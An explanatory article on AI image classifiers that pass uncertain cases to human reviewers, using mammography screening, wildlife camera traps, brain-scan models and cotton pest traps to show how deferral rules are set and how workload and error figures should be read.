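# Human review of images that AI classifiers defer: workload and error in agriculture and clinical screening

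## What does it mean for an image classifier to defer a case?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as mammograms with and without signs of cancer, leaves with and without disease, or trap photographs with and without a particular pest. Most classifiers give an answer for every picture, even when the answer is little better than a guess. A classifier that defers labels only the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a human reviewer, who may be a radiologist, a fruit grader, an entomologist or an analyst at an agency that pays farm subsidies.

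Deferral appeals mostly because it could save labour. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers but doubles the work. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, call this a growing problem because experienced readers are becoming scarce. If a classifier could decide the clear cases, readers could spend their time on the rest. In much of what is called AI triage, however, a person still looks at every image.

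### From the camera to the reviewer

Wildlife photography offers a simple case. Roughly seven in ten pictures taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera, and somebody has to remove the blanks. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built for this job, in which a group of trained models gives each picture a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 indicates an animal, and a score near 0 indicates an empty scene.

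Two thresholds then divide the range into three parts. Suppose they are 0.2 and 0.8 (invented values). A picture that scores 0.05 goes into the blank pile and one that scores 0.93 goes into the animal pile. These are automatic cases, which nobody reviews. A picture that scores 0.55 goes to a reviewer, whose answer is final. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the models are right nine times in ten.

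The deferral rate is the share of all images that the system passes to a person. Bondi and colleagues set a ceiling on this rate, searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the best accuracy under it, and settled on a rate of 1%. On the data they used for this, the models alone were right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. A perfect rule for choosing between the two on each image would have reached 99.4%, so both were wrong on only 0.6% of images. Deferral can help mainly because the models and the volunteers mostly made mistakes on different images.

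*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulates the same two-threshold design on mammograms from past German screening exams. The classifier handled the exams it was confident about, whether normal or suspicious, and left the uncertain ones to a radiologist. On data from two screening sites not used in training, it correctly cleared 63.0% of exams as normal, which leaves at most 37% for the radiologist, a limit far above 1%. Deferral rates depend on the thresholds people choose as much as on the classifier.

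### Two kinds of mistake

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is. In mammography, sensitivity is the share of mammograms showing cancer that the reader or classifier identifies, and specificity is the share of mammograms without cancer that it correctly clears. In the data from those two sites, a single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%.

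Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, so their data left out interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. The 87.2% is therefore a share of the cancers that two radiologists together had found, and the share of all cancers present would be lower.

The number of errors these percentages produce depends on prevalence, the share of images that contain the thing sought. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that screening in Norway found cancer in 0.63% of examinations in 2024. If we take that as a rough prevalence and, purely for illustration, apply the German radiologists' figures, 10,000 mammograms would include 63 cancers, of which one reader would find 55 and miss 8. The same reader would also mark about 656 healthy women as suspicious, or about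 twelve false alarms for every cancer found. This is one reason why programmes hold a further discussion before they call anyone back.

Low prevalence also makes a plain error rate misleading. A program that labelled every one of those mammograms normal would find no cancer, yet it would be wrong only 0.63% of the time. A program that gave all the Serengeti pictures their most common label would be wrong about 30% of the time, so its failure would be obvious from the error rate.

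### Adding up the errors

In a system with true deferral every image has exactly one final judge, the classifier or the reviewer. The errors of the whole are therefore the errors of the two piles, each weighted by its size. With d for the deferral rate:

total error = (1 − d) × error on automatic cases + d × reviewer error on deferred cases

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images and defers 2,000 of them to human reviewers. It misclassifies 1% of the 8,000 images it handles itself, and it would have misclassified 20% of the deferred images if forced to answer. The reviewers misclassify 5% of the images they receive.

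| | Images | Errors, classifier alone | Errors, with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cases | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 80 (1%) |
| Deferred cases | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 100 (5%) |
| All images | 10,000 | 480 (4.8%) | 180 (1.8%) |

The formula gives an overall error rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. The whole improvement comes from the deferred images. It equals the deferral rate times the difference between the classifier's and the reviewers' error rates on those images, which is 0.2 × (20% − 5%) = 3 percentage points, or 300 errors. If the reviewers had also erred on 20% of those images, their 2,000 readings would not have reduced the number of errors. Better reviewers would not reduce the 80 errors among the automatic cases, because no reviewer sees them.

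The reviewer error in the formula is the error on deferred images, which are usually the difficult ones, so a radiologist's or grader's error rate on routine work can't stand in for it. It can also vary for the same person. Bondi and colleagues found that people's accuracy on deferred images depended on the information the system gave them about the deferral, whereas most earlier work had assumed that people would behave as they do alone. The formula counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, so a screening programme has to do the calculation separately for each type of error.

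Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea of deferring a case to 1970, when Chow and Hellman each studied classifiers that may decline to answer, though they also cite a 1958 paper on the subject by Flores. Chow's version, the reject option, trades errors against refusals. Work on selective prediction kept that trade-off, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017, according to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026). Selective prediction is usually judged by accuracy on the answered cases and the rate of refusal, which don't measure what happens to refused cases. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2017 and Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020, trains a rule that sends a case to a person when the person is likely to do better, after counting the cost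 of review. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, believe theirs is the first test of learning to defer on medical images with actual human readings. On their main dataset of 324 chest X-rays, the classic form of the method was no more accurate than the classifier working alone (both 92.0%).

### Four arrangements with similar names

The formula applies only to true deferral, in which some images get no human review. This is still unusual in clinical screening. One prospective test took place in Spain, where 31,301 women had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024. In the AI strategy, exams that the classifier rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to the abstract carried by France's Institut national du cancer. Radiologists read about a third of the exams this way, Allegretto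 reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. But the same women's exams also went through standard double reading in parallel, so none of the women depended on the classifier alone.

The other three arrangements are easiest to understand in relation to double reading, in which two people judge each image independently and a further reader or a discussion settles disagreements. A classifier can change how many people read an image while still leaving at least one reader for every image. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for instance, most mammograms had one reader and the riskiest had two. Sossavi and colleagues classify this as "triage", along with designs that do skip images, but note that in the Swedish trial "no exam was skipped".

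Alternatively, the classifier can replace the second reader, so that one radiologist reads every image and the classifier supplies the other opinion. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers two variants. In the first, the classifier's opinion replaces the second reading whenever it matches the radiologist's. In the other, it does so only when both would send the woman home. In either variant, a disagreement goes to a second human, and the paper calls such a case "deferred" even though a radiologist has already looked at it.

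Lastly, the classifier can add a mark or score to every image to advise the readers, who still read them all. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM, used AI this way. In German practice, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and if either finds them suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall her for more tests.

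A quick way to place a paper, whatever words it uses, is to look for the number of images that no person opened.

### Why workload figures do not carry over

In a double-reading programme, the invented 10,000 images would need 20,000 readings. If the classifier is confident about the same 8,000 images, the number of readings it saves depends on how the programme uses it, even though it performs equally well in every case. If nobody reads those 8,000, the programme saves 16,000 readings, or 80%. If one person reads them instead of two, it saves 40%. If the classifier replaces the second reader on all 10,000 images, it saves 50%, before counting any work to resolve disagreements. If the classifier only advises the two readers, it saves no readings.

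de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran close to this comparison on real mammograms. They took one AI product and 10,889 women in the north-east of Scotland and worked out 17 ways of combining them, mostly by simulation. The change in reading workload ran from a 6% increase, when the AI picked out exams for an extra look after two people had passed them, to a 44% decrease, when it stood in for the second reader wherever it agreed with the first. A human read every image in both. Smaller choices mattered too: the main workflow saved 31% of readings if one person settled the disputed cases, but 19% if three did.

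Second-reader schemes tend to lose their savings to the arbitration of disputed cases. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues collected, replacing one reader halved the initial readings, but the number of exams that went to arbitration rose by 270% in one study and by more than 300% in another. Most designs that let some images skip human reading altogether show no such increase. The review reports that triage saves 44 to 70% of initial readings, but this range needs some care because the review's table also includes an American simulation in which the classifier dismissed only 19% of exams. That programme used single reading, so each dismissed exam saved one reading rather than two.

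The unit can also differ. PRAIM's adviser arrangement removed no readings, but Sossavi and colleagues report that the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds, or 43%. This does not replicate the 44% from Scotland, which refers to the number of readings, not the seconds spent on each. Neither figure gives the share of images that a service could leave unread.

Reading mammograms is only part of radiologists' work, so halving it saves a much smaller share of their time. Hovda and colleagues estimated that Norwegian radiologists spend a combined 6.5 working years annually on reading screening mammograms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve this, saving an estimated 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. If the share of women recalled rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, however, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI had freed.

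A figure from one system may not apply to another, even when both truly defer cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of systems that clear X-rays without human review, found that the share they handled ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across studies. Much of this variation came from differences in who was sampled. The share was above 40% in studies that drew on the general population, and 54.8% in one with more than half a million X-rays, which the review takes as a realistic benchmark. A hospital whose patients are mostly ill has fewer normal images to clear, so its reviewers can expect to see a larger share of the images.

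## How does the system choose which images to send to a person?

Most systems choose images based on the classifier's scores. In a neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, the last step gives each category a score, and the scores add up to 1. A camera-trap photograph might score 0.70 for zebra, 0.20 for wildebeest and 0.10 for all other species together. The highest score is the confidence score. The simplest rule is to keep the classifier's answer if the confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise defer the image to a person.

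### One threshold

An early large test of this rule used the Serengeti photographs. Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, trained networks to name 48 species. On pictures that experts had labelled, the combined networks were right 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the volunteers. With a threshold of 43%, the answers the networks kept were as accurate as the volunteers', and the networks could still label 97.2% of the animal pictures.

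With 48 species to choose from, a score of 0.43 can be far higher than the next-highest score, so a threshold below one half is not necessarily lax. The images it deferred were also ones the networks tended to get wrong. If the two accuracy figures describe the same test set, the networks would have been right on only about a third of the 2.8% they deferred.

Counting the animals was harder for the networks, which gave the correct count in 63.1% of pictures, against 90.0% for volunteers. The confidence threshold therefore had to rise to 79%, and the networks could handle only 44.5% of the animal pictures. Changing the question raised the deferral rate on the same kind of picture from about 3% to more than 55%.

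The study's best-known claim is that 99.3% of the labelling could be automatic. That figure counts all the empty pictures, three quarters of the total, as automatic, on the assumption that volunteers recognise an empty picture as accurately as they name a species. Nobody had measured this at the time, but the 96.1% accuracy that Bondi and colleagues later reported for individual volunteers suggests that the assumption was reasonable. The 17,000 hours of saved labour are also an estimate, since no volunteers worked alongside the system.

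### Two thresholds and a ceiling

For the middle band of scores that their system deferred, Bondi and colleagues chose the two edges by solving a small optimisation problem:

maximise accuracy(θ₁, θ₂), subject to deferral rate(θ₁, θ₂) ≤ r

θ₁ and θ₂ are the lower and upper thresholds, and r is the ceiling. Accuracy is measured for the whole system, using volunteers' recorded answers as the reviews. The search tries every pair of thresholds on a grid. Steps of 0.01 give 5,151 pairs, which is little work for a computer.

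The best band does not have to be centred on 0.5, because the calculation includes the volunteers' answers. If volunteers were especially good at spotting distant animals that the models scored around 0.3, the band would move down to include those scores.

In the field, the share of images inside the band could differ from the 1% ceiling that Bondi and colleagues chose. They tuned the thresholds on a balanced set, from which they had removed many of the empty pictures. Most pictures in the field are empty, so the scores would have a different spread.

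### Entropy and disagreement

The confidence score ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Entropy takes it into account. For scores p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and it is zero when one category has all the probability. Suppose a classifier sorts leaves into rust, blight and healthy. One leaf scores 0.50, 0.50 and 0, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Another scores 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives 1.5 bits. Their confidence scores are identical, but a system that defers everything above 1.2 bits would send only the second leaf to a person.

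With two categories, entropy depends only on how far the score is from 0.5, so a limit on entropy is equivalent to two thresholds at equal distances from 0.5. Entropy can be a convenient way to set those thresholds, and a Dutch breast-screening study used it to pick out uncertain mammograms.

Disagreement between several models can indicate doubt that their average score doesn't show. Suppose three models each give one leaf a 0.80 chance of disease, and give another leaf 0.99, 0.97 and 0.44. Both leaves average 0.80, so a threshold of 0.75 accepts both. The gap between the highest and lowest score is 0 for the first leaf and 0.55 for the second, so a rule that defers any image with a gap above 0.3 would send only the second to a person.

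A system can also defer images for which a single model gives different answers across repeated runs. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (Fabian, Miao and colleagues, 2023) introduces WildMatch, which describes a photograph in words and matches the description to a text about each kind of animal. It usually does this five times, and its confidence score is the share of runs that give the most common answer, so four matching answers out of five give 0.8. On photographs from the Magdalena region of Colombia, WildMatch was right about 70% of the time overall and more than 85% of the time on the 70% of pictures it did not defer. It had no training on local pictures. A conventional classifier trained on them reached 93.9% without deferring any, so agreement between runs is mainly useful where nobody has yet labelled local images.

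### Unusable and unfamiliar images

An ordinary species classifier has no score for "none of these". If it was trained without goats and receives a picture of one, its 48 scores will still add up to 1, and one of them may be high. Many systems therefore need a check before the classifier. In the Serengeti study, a separate network first detected whether the picture contained an animal. For a medical image, the check might be whether it shows the right part of the body from the right angle.

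Images with blurred, dark or partly hidden subjects also need a check, but sending them to a reviewer may not be the best option. Fabian and colleagues point out that such images are difficult even for experts. If the reviewer does no better than the classifier, taking a new photograph, where possible, would be more useful.

A system can also defer for reasons that have little to do with the image, such as a software setting. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on brain scans. They counted an unreadable or unfinished answer as a deferral. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Under a limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of text), it answered only 66.8% of the time, so a reviewer would have received about a third of the scans. With a limit of 8,192,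 it answered more than 99% of the time, and its sensitivity on the scans it answered under both limits hardly changed.

### What a review costs

A threshold can come from trial and error, but it can also come from the price of a review. This is the idea behind Chow's rule. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs c, and let p be the true probability that an image shows disease. The expected cost of answering "disease" is then 1 − p, the cost of answering "healthy" is p, and the cost of deferring is c. The cheapest choice is to

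- answer "disease" if p is above 1 − c,
- answer "healthy" if p is below c,
- defer if p is anywhere between.

If c is 0.2, five reviews count as much as one mistake, and the system defers every image with p between 0.2 and 0.8. If a review counted for more than half a mistake, the system would never defer, because choosing the more likely class would be wrong at most half the time on average. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule doesn't require an exact value of p. When c is 0.2, the system makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

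In screening, missing a disease is much worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.1 for a review (invented figures). If p is the probability of disease, "healthy" has the lowest expected penalty only when 20p is below 0.1, which means p is below 0.5%. "Disease" still requires a probability above 90%. The system sends images between those thresholds to a person, so the classifier has to be almost certain that an image is healthy before it can clear it.

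Chow's rule requires the true probability, p, but a classifier outputs only a score. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the true probability is hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks.

### Comparing the classifier with the reviewer

Chow's rule also charges the same amount for every review, as if reviewers were equally reliable on all images. Learning to defer adds the reviewer's own mistakes to the bill. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a loss for the classifier and reviewer together. With a fixed review cost c, it is

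L = E[ 1(h ≠ y) · 1(keep) + (1(m ≠ y) + c) · 1(defer) ]

In this formula, y is the correct answer, h is the classifier's answer and m is the reviewer's. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false, and E means the average over all images. A kept image has a loss of 1 if the classifier is wrong. A deferred image has a loss of c, plus 1 if the reviewer is wrong. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also allows a separate weight on the reviewer's mistakes.

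The ideal rule follows from comparing the two costs for a single image. Keeping it costs, on average, 1 − P(classifier right). Deferring it costs 1 − P(reviewer right) + c. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

P(reviewer right) − c > P(classifier right)

Suppose the classifier has a 90% chance of being right, the reviewer has a 93% chance, and the penalty for a review is 5 percentage points. Subtracting the penalty from the reviewer's 93% leaves 88%, which is below the classifier's 90%, so the system should keep the case. If reviewers never made mistakes, the rule would be the same as Chow's.

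The ideal rule and a plain confidence threshold can disagree in both directions, as these invented cases show.

| Image | Classifier right | Reviewer right | Reviewer minus cost | Threshold of 85% | Ideal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 90% | 93% | 88% | keep | keep |
| Blurred picture | 60% | 62% | 57% | defer | keep |
| Faint sign known to experts | 90% | 98% | 93% | keep | defer |

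The rule leaves the blurred picture to the classifier, which is wrong 40% of the time, because the reviewer would hardly do better. A clinic might prefer to repeat the scan, but the formula doesn't include that option.

In practice, nobody knows these probabilities. A hospital's files contain one radiologist's answer for an image, which was either right or wrong. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add a "defer" output to the network's categories. During training, each image raises the score of its correct category and, if the reviewer got that image right, the score of "defer" too. The trained network defers whenever "defer" has the highest score. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, in the ideal limit, this procedure produces the rule above with c set to zero.

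An easier method is to train the classifier first and then compare its confidence with an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data well. If the reviewer is perfect on one of two groups of patients, training should concentrate on the other, but a classifier trained without regard to the reviewer will be fitted to both groups and may do badly on each.

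Some later versions combine learning to defer with an explicit measure of uncertainty. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, did this for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. They deferred 36% of patients, where the method without the uncertainty measure deferred 69%, for the same F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct.)

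### CoDoC: learning when to use a finished classifier

A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues therefore built CoDoC, which leaves the classifier unchanged and learns only which of its scores should send an image to a person. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

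CoDoC uses the classifier's score, the clinicians' reading and the confirmed diagnosis from each past case. From these it estimates, for every possible score, whether the clinicians or the classifier did better. The user decides how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they did better.

The main difference from a search for two thresholds is that it smooths these estimates. When the past cases include few cancers, many pairs of thresholds perform equally well on them, so the choice of pair is arbitrary. Smoothing removes most of this arbitrariness. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods on large datasets, but smoothing did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

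All CoDoC results come from replaying past cases, which assumes that clinicians would read a deferred image as they did before. The largest mammography test covered 25,856 women at two English centres, of whom 414 had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. In one setting, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0% while specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. Dvijotham and colleagues count this specificity as no worse because they allowed a margin of five points. In a group of this size, a one-point drop means about 250 more healthy women receive a false alarm. Another setting raised specificity to 96.9%, with sensitivity at 68.3%. By these figures, it removed about a fifth of the false alarms, although Dvijotham and colleagues give 25% in their abstract.

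In the American dataset, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and roughly halved the number of readings. The test half of that dataset had only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% means 29 were detected.

The tuberculosis results are more instructive because deferral sometimes failed to help. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka and applied CoDoC to five commercial classifiers. For three of them, specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, and the system required one human reading for every three or four people. The other two classifiers, which were the strongest, gained nothing. To check whether CoDoC was the problem, Dvijotham and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by tuning it on the test cases and allowing up to ten separate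 bands of scores, but the gain was still almost zero. The scores of those two classifiers contained too little information about where a radiologist would do better, so any rule based on the score alone would also have failed.

A system can more easily combine the strengths of radiologists and classifiers when those strengths depend on the stage of disease. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a decision system for liver scarring in which radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the classifier was better at recognising early scarring. The system needed 73.7% to 92.0% fewer radiologist assessments.

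### Learning to defer with real radiologists

Most tests of learning to defer have used simulated reviewers, but the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues used real readings from up to ten radiologists. In that study, the classic method did no better than the classifier alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that 324 images were too few and that the method learned accidental patterns.

Another version of the system could decide by itself, defer to a radiologist, or defer to a radiologist and show them the AI's opinion. It reached 97.5% accuracy while deferring 38.2% of cases. Radiologists alone were 91.9% accurate, and radiologists who always saw the AI's opinion were 92.3% accurate.

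A gain of five points is large, but the way the system achieved it limits what it means for a hospital. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each of 14 possible findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and the deferral rule also worked finding by finding. It did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, and adding general image features made it worse. The system had apparently learned who is good at which finding, which is useful, but it can't tell a hard fracture from an easy one. If a rule that uses only the name defers fractures, it defers them on every X-ray, so somebody has to open every image. The 38.2% therefore doesn't estimate the share of X-rays that reach a radiologist.

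Sun and colleagues also pooled the answers of different radiologists, who had read different images, into one artificial reader, which hides each person's strengths and weaknesses. On two larger datasets, the three-option version again did best, with 98.8% and 96.9%, and there the classic method also beat the classifier alone. But those datasets had no readings made with AI guidance, so Sun and colleagues simulated them. On the 324 X-rays, a simple training method outperformed one with a loss function designed for learning to defer, which fits poorly with the theory.

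When the reviewers are kept separate, the standard training method gets worse as their number grows, even if the new ones are good, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt*. Each reviewer who is right about an image pushes up a "defer" output, and together these outputs outweigh the correct category. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of belonging to one category and a 10% chance of belonging to another. With one reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the network's targets for the two categories are 0.50 and 0.06. With eight such reviewers, the targets shrink to 0.12 and 0.01, which makes it harder for the network to tell which category is correct.

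The effect also appeared with real people on MiceBone, an image dataset with labels from several annotators. Going from two reviewers to eight raised the error of the whole system from 15.2% to 16.7% and the deferral rate from 39% to 56%, so the reviewers had more work. Liu and colleagues propose giving credit to only one correct reviewer per image, the one the network already rates highest. With eight reviewers, this lowered the error to 13.4% and brought the deferral rate back to 39%.

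### Confident mistakes

These rules do little to catch images that the classifier gets wrong with a high score. A threshold defers the images with the lowest scores first, so a misclassified image with a score of 0.99 reaches a reviewer only if nearly all the other images do too.

Poor calibration is one source of such mistakes. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten images scored 0.9 have the correct label. The conventional wildlife classifier that Fabian and colleagues tested was overconfident. In its worst range of scores, the gap between score and accuracy was 39 percentage points, compared with 9 for WildMatch. An average over all images can hide such a gap, since the conventional classifier's average gap was slightly smaller than WildMatch's (3 points compared with 4).

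Recalibrating a classifier by rescaling its scores helps with Chow's rule and the ideal deferral rule, because both compare a probability with a cost. It doesn't help a threshold separate right answers from wrong ones, because the usual rescaling leaves the images in the same order.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found an extreme case of bad ordering. They tested eight models that classified single brain-scan slices by whether they showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and generated a confidence from 0 to 100 as text. For 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, no confidence threshold gave an error rate of 5% or less among any model's accepted answers, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. With 10% errors allowed, the best model's answers could be accepted for 24.4% of the slices, compared with at most 2.5% for any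 other model. Ordinary classifiers use an internal score rather than a confidence generated as text, so these results don't show that ordinary scores would fail as badly.

The confidence in this study mostly reflected which answer a model gave. Gemma-4-12B, the best of the eight at a 10% limit, averaged 0.97 when it answered "yes" and about 0.91 when it answered "no", whether it was right or wrong. The link between confidence and correctness then depends on the patients. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues express this part of the link as

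q(1 − q) × (confidence in "yes" − confidence in "no") × (share of "yes" right − share of "no" right)

where q is the share of "yes" answers. Among the glioma patients, about 83% of Gemma's "yes" answers were right and 44% of its "no" answers, so the last factor was positive and higher confidence went with being right. Among healthy volunteers every "yes" was wrong and every "no" was right. The factor became −1, and higher confidence went with being wrong, although nothing in the model had changed.

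A test on healthy people alone can therefore be badly misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed within a 20% error limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring any slices, but it recognised only 4.2% of the abnormal slices from patients.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can become inaccurate when the classifier is used on a population where disease is more or less common. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on images of which half show disease. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of disease. If a screening programme uses the same classifier where 1 image in 100 shows disease, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The odds after a score of 0.9 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. If the programme accepts disease calls at that score without human review, about 11 in 12 of them will be wrong, compared with 1 in 10 in the original population.

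A change of camera or crop can cause similar errors even when the subjects stay the same. Fabian and colleagues note that a classifier may learn to recognise flying bats by their motion blur. A new camera with a slower shutter could blur birds too, and the classifier might then label them as bats with high confidence. In the brain-scan study, the skull had been digitally removed from the patients' images but not from the volunteers', so the two groups differed in image preparation as well as in health.

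The remedy with the most evidence in these studies is to retune the deferral rule on local cases. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved a mammography classifier to an American screening centre whose exams it had not processed before, its accuracy dropped. They retuned CoDoC on 8,783 exams from the centre, 139 of them with cancer. The combined system then had a specificity 3.2 points higher than the radiologists' at similar sensitivity, with 55% fewer readings. Retuning required a radiologist's reading and a known outcome for every exam, including those the classifier would otherwise have decided alone. A programme that collects readings only for deferred images doesn't have that information for the cases its classifier decides alone.

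## How is deferral used in farming, and how well does it work?

Farm photographs change from one season to the next, so a deferral rule that worked last year may need retuning this year. There is much less evidence on how well such rules work in farming than in clinical screening, which has randomised trials. The most complete test of a farm system that defers doubtful photographs to a person is a simulation that assumes the person never makes a mistake. Field measurements cover only parts of the process, such as how long farmers wait for an answer and how often they dispute a satellite finding.

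### Cotton traps in India

Pink and American bollworms are moths whose larvae eat into cotton bolls, the fruit that holds the fibre. Farmers in India monitor them with pheromone traps, which use a synthetic scent to attract the males. The Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Wadhwani AI) built a phone app called CottonAce to count the catch. The farmer empties the trap onto a white sheet of paper and photographs the catch. A detection model draws a box around each suspected bollworm, and the app uses the number of boxes to give advice about spraying.

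As more people used the app, its developers received photographs they had not planned for. *BOLLWM* (White, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 47,851 images, about 41% of which contain no pests. Some of these show an empty sheet because the trap had caught nothing. Others show household objects because people were trying out the app or demonstrating it.

*A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment* (White, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) also reports that a model trained on earlier seasons counted less accurately with each new season. Adding photographs from the new season to the training set always helped. But the developers only receive those photographs once the season is under way, and poor rural connections limit how often they can send out a new model.

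White and colleagues' first remedy was to give no advice on doubtful photographs. Their rule ignores boxes below a minimum score, takes the median score of the rest and rejects the photograph if the median is too low. To find the most that rejection could reduce the error, they removed the photographs with the largest counting errors. In the main season of 2020, removing the worst 10% would have cut the average error by almost 66%. No rule used in practice can match that, because it would require knowing the correct counts in advance. Their own rule reduced the error, but a farmer whose photograph it rejected would still have had to decide whether to spray.

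### A phone, a server and a person

Agrawal, Papanai and White (2024), in *Maintaining User Trust Through Multistage Uncertainty Aware Inference*, describe a system that gives such farmers a late answer instead of none. It has three stages:

1. A small model on the phone examines the photograph. It works offline and fits in an app of about 50 megabytes, the most that many users are willing to download.
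2. If the phone model abstains, the app sends the photograph to a model on a remote server, which has about four times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).
3. If the server model abstains as well, a human expert judges the photograph.

The advice depends on the number of bollworms. The farmer need not do anything if there are none, should be cautious if there are one to seven, and should spray if there are eight or more.

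Detection models propose many boxes, most of them wrong and with scores close to zero, so a standard model discards every box below a single cut-off. Agrawal and colleagues instead count the boxes above a low cut-off and those above a high one. If both counts lead to the same alert, the farmer receives it; otherwise, the model abstains.

Suppose a photograph has nine boxes above the low cut-off but only six above the high one. Nine bollworms would mean "spray" and six would mean "caution", so the phone model passes the photograph to the server. The table gives other invented cases.

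| Boxes above low cut-off | Boxes above high cut-off | The two alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | spray, caution | abstain |
| 30 | 12 | spray, spray | spray |
| 8 | 7 | spray, caution | abstain |
| 6 | 1 | caution, caution | caution |
| 1 | 0 | caution, no action | abstain |

The rule sends an image to the server only if doubt about the count could change the advice. It doesn't send an image with counts of 30 and 12, because the farmer should spray either way. When the advice depends on whether the count is 1 or 0, a crumb of soil that looks slightly like a moth is enough to send an image of an empty sheet.

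The rule fails when every moth in a photograph scores below the low cut-off. Both counts are then zero, so the app advises no action and nobody reviews the photograph, however many moths are on the paper.

The expert's workload depends on how often both models abstain. For example, if the phone model abstained on 20% of 10,000 photographs and the server model abstained on a third of those 2,000, about 670 photographs would reach an expert, or 6.7% of the total. These rates are hypothetical. Agrawal and colleagues do not report what share of photographs reached an expert in the field.

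### What the cotton test measured

The test used 2,093 photographs from the collection that farmers and farm advisers built up, and each of the three alerts was correct for roughly a third of them. Agrawal and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and around 0 for guesses. The coefficient rose as the phone model deferred more photographs.

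Some of this rise was inevitable because no expert took part. Whenever both models abstained, Agrawal and colleagues filled in the correct answer, so a system that sent every photograph to the expert would have had a perfect score. Real experts would do worse. White and colleagues had found that annotators disagreed about photographs with poor image quality or unusual backgrounds, and those are probably the most likely to reach the last stage. If experts misjudged 10% of the 670 photographs in the example above, the system would make 67 errors that the simulation leaves out.

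Agrawal and colleagues also plotted false alarms, meaning wrong recommendations to spray. The three-stage system had fewer than the phone model alone at every deferral rate, and fewer than the server model alone at some rates. The gap was most noticeable when the phone model abstained on less than 20% of photographs, the range they consider acceptable in practice. They smoothed the curves with running medians because the underlying values varied so much.

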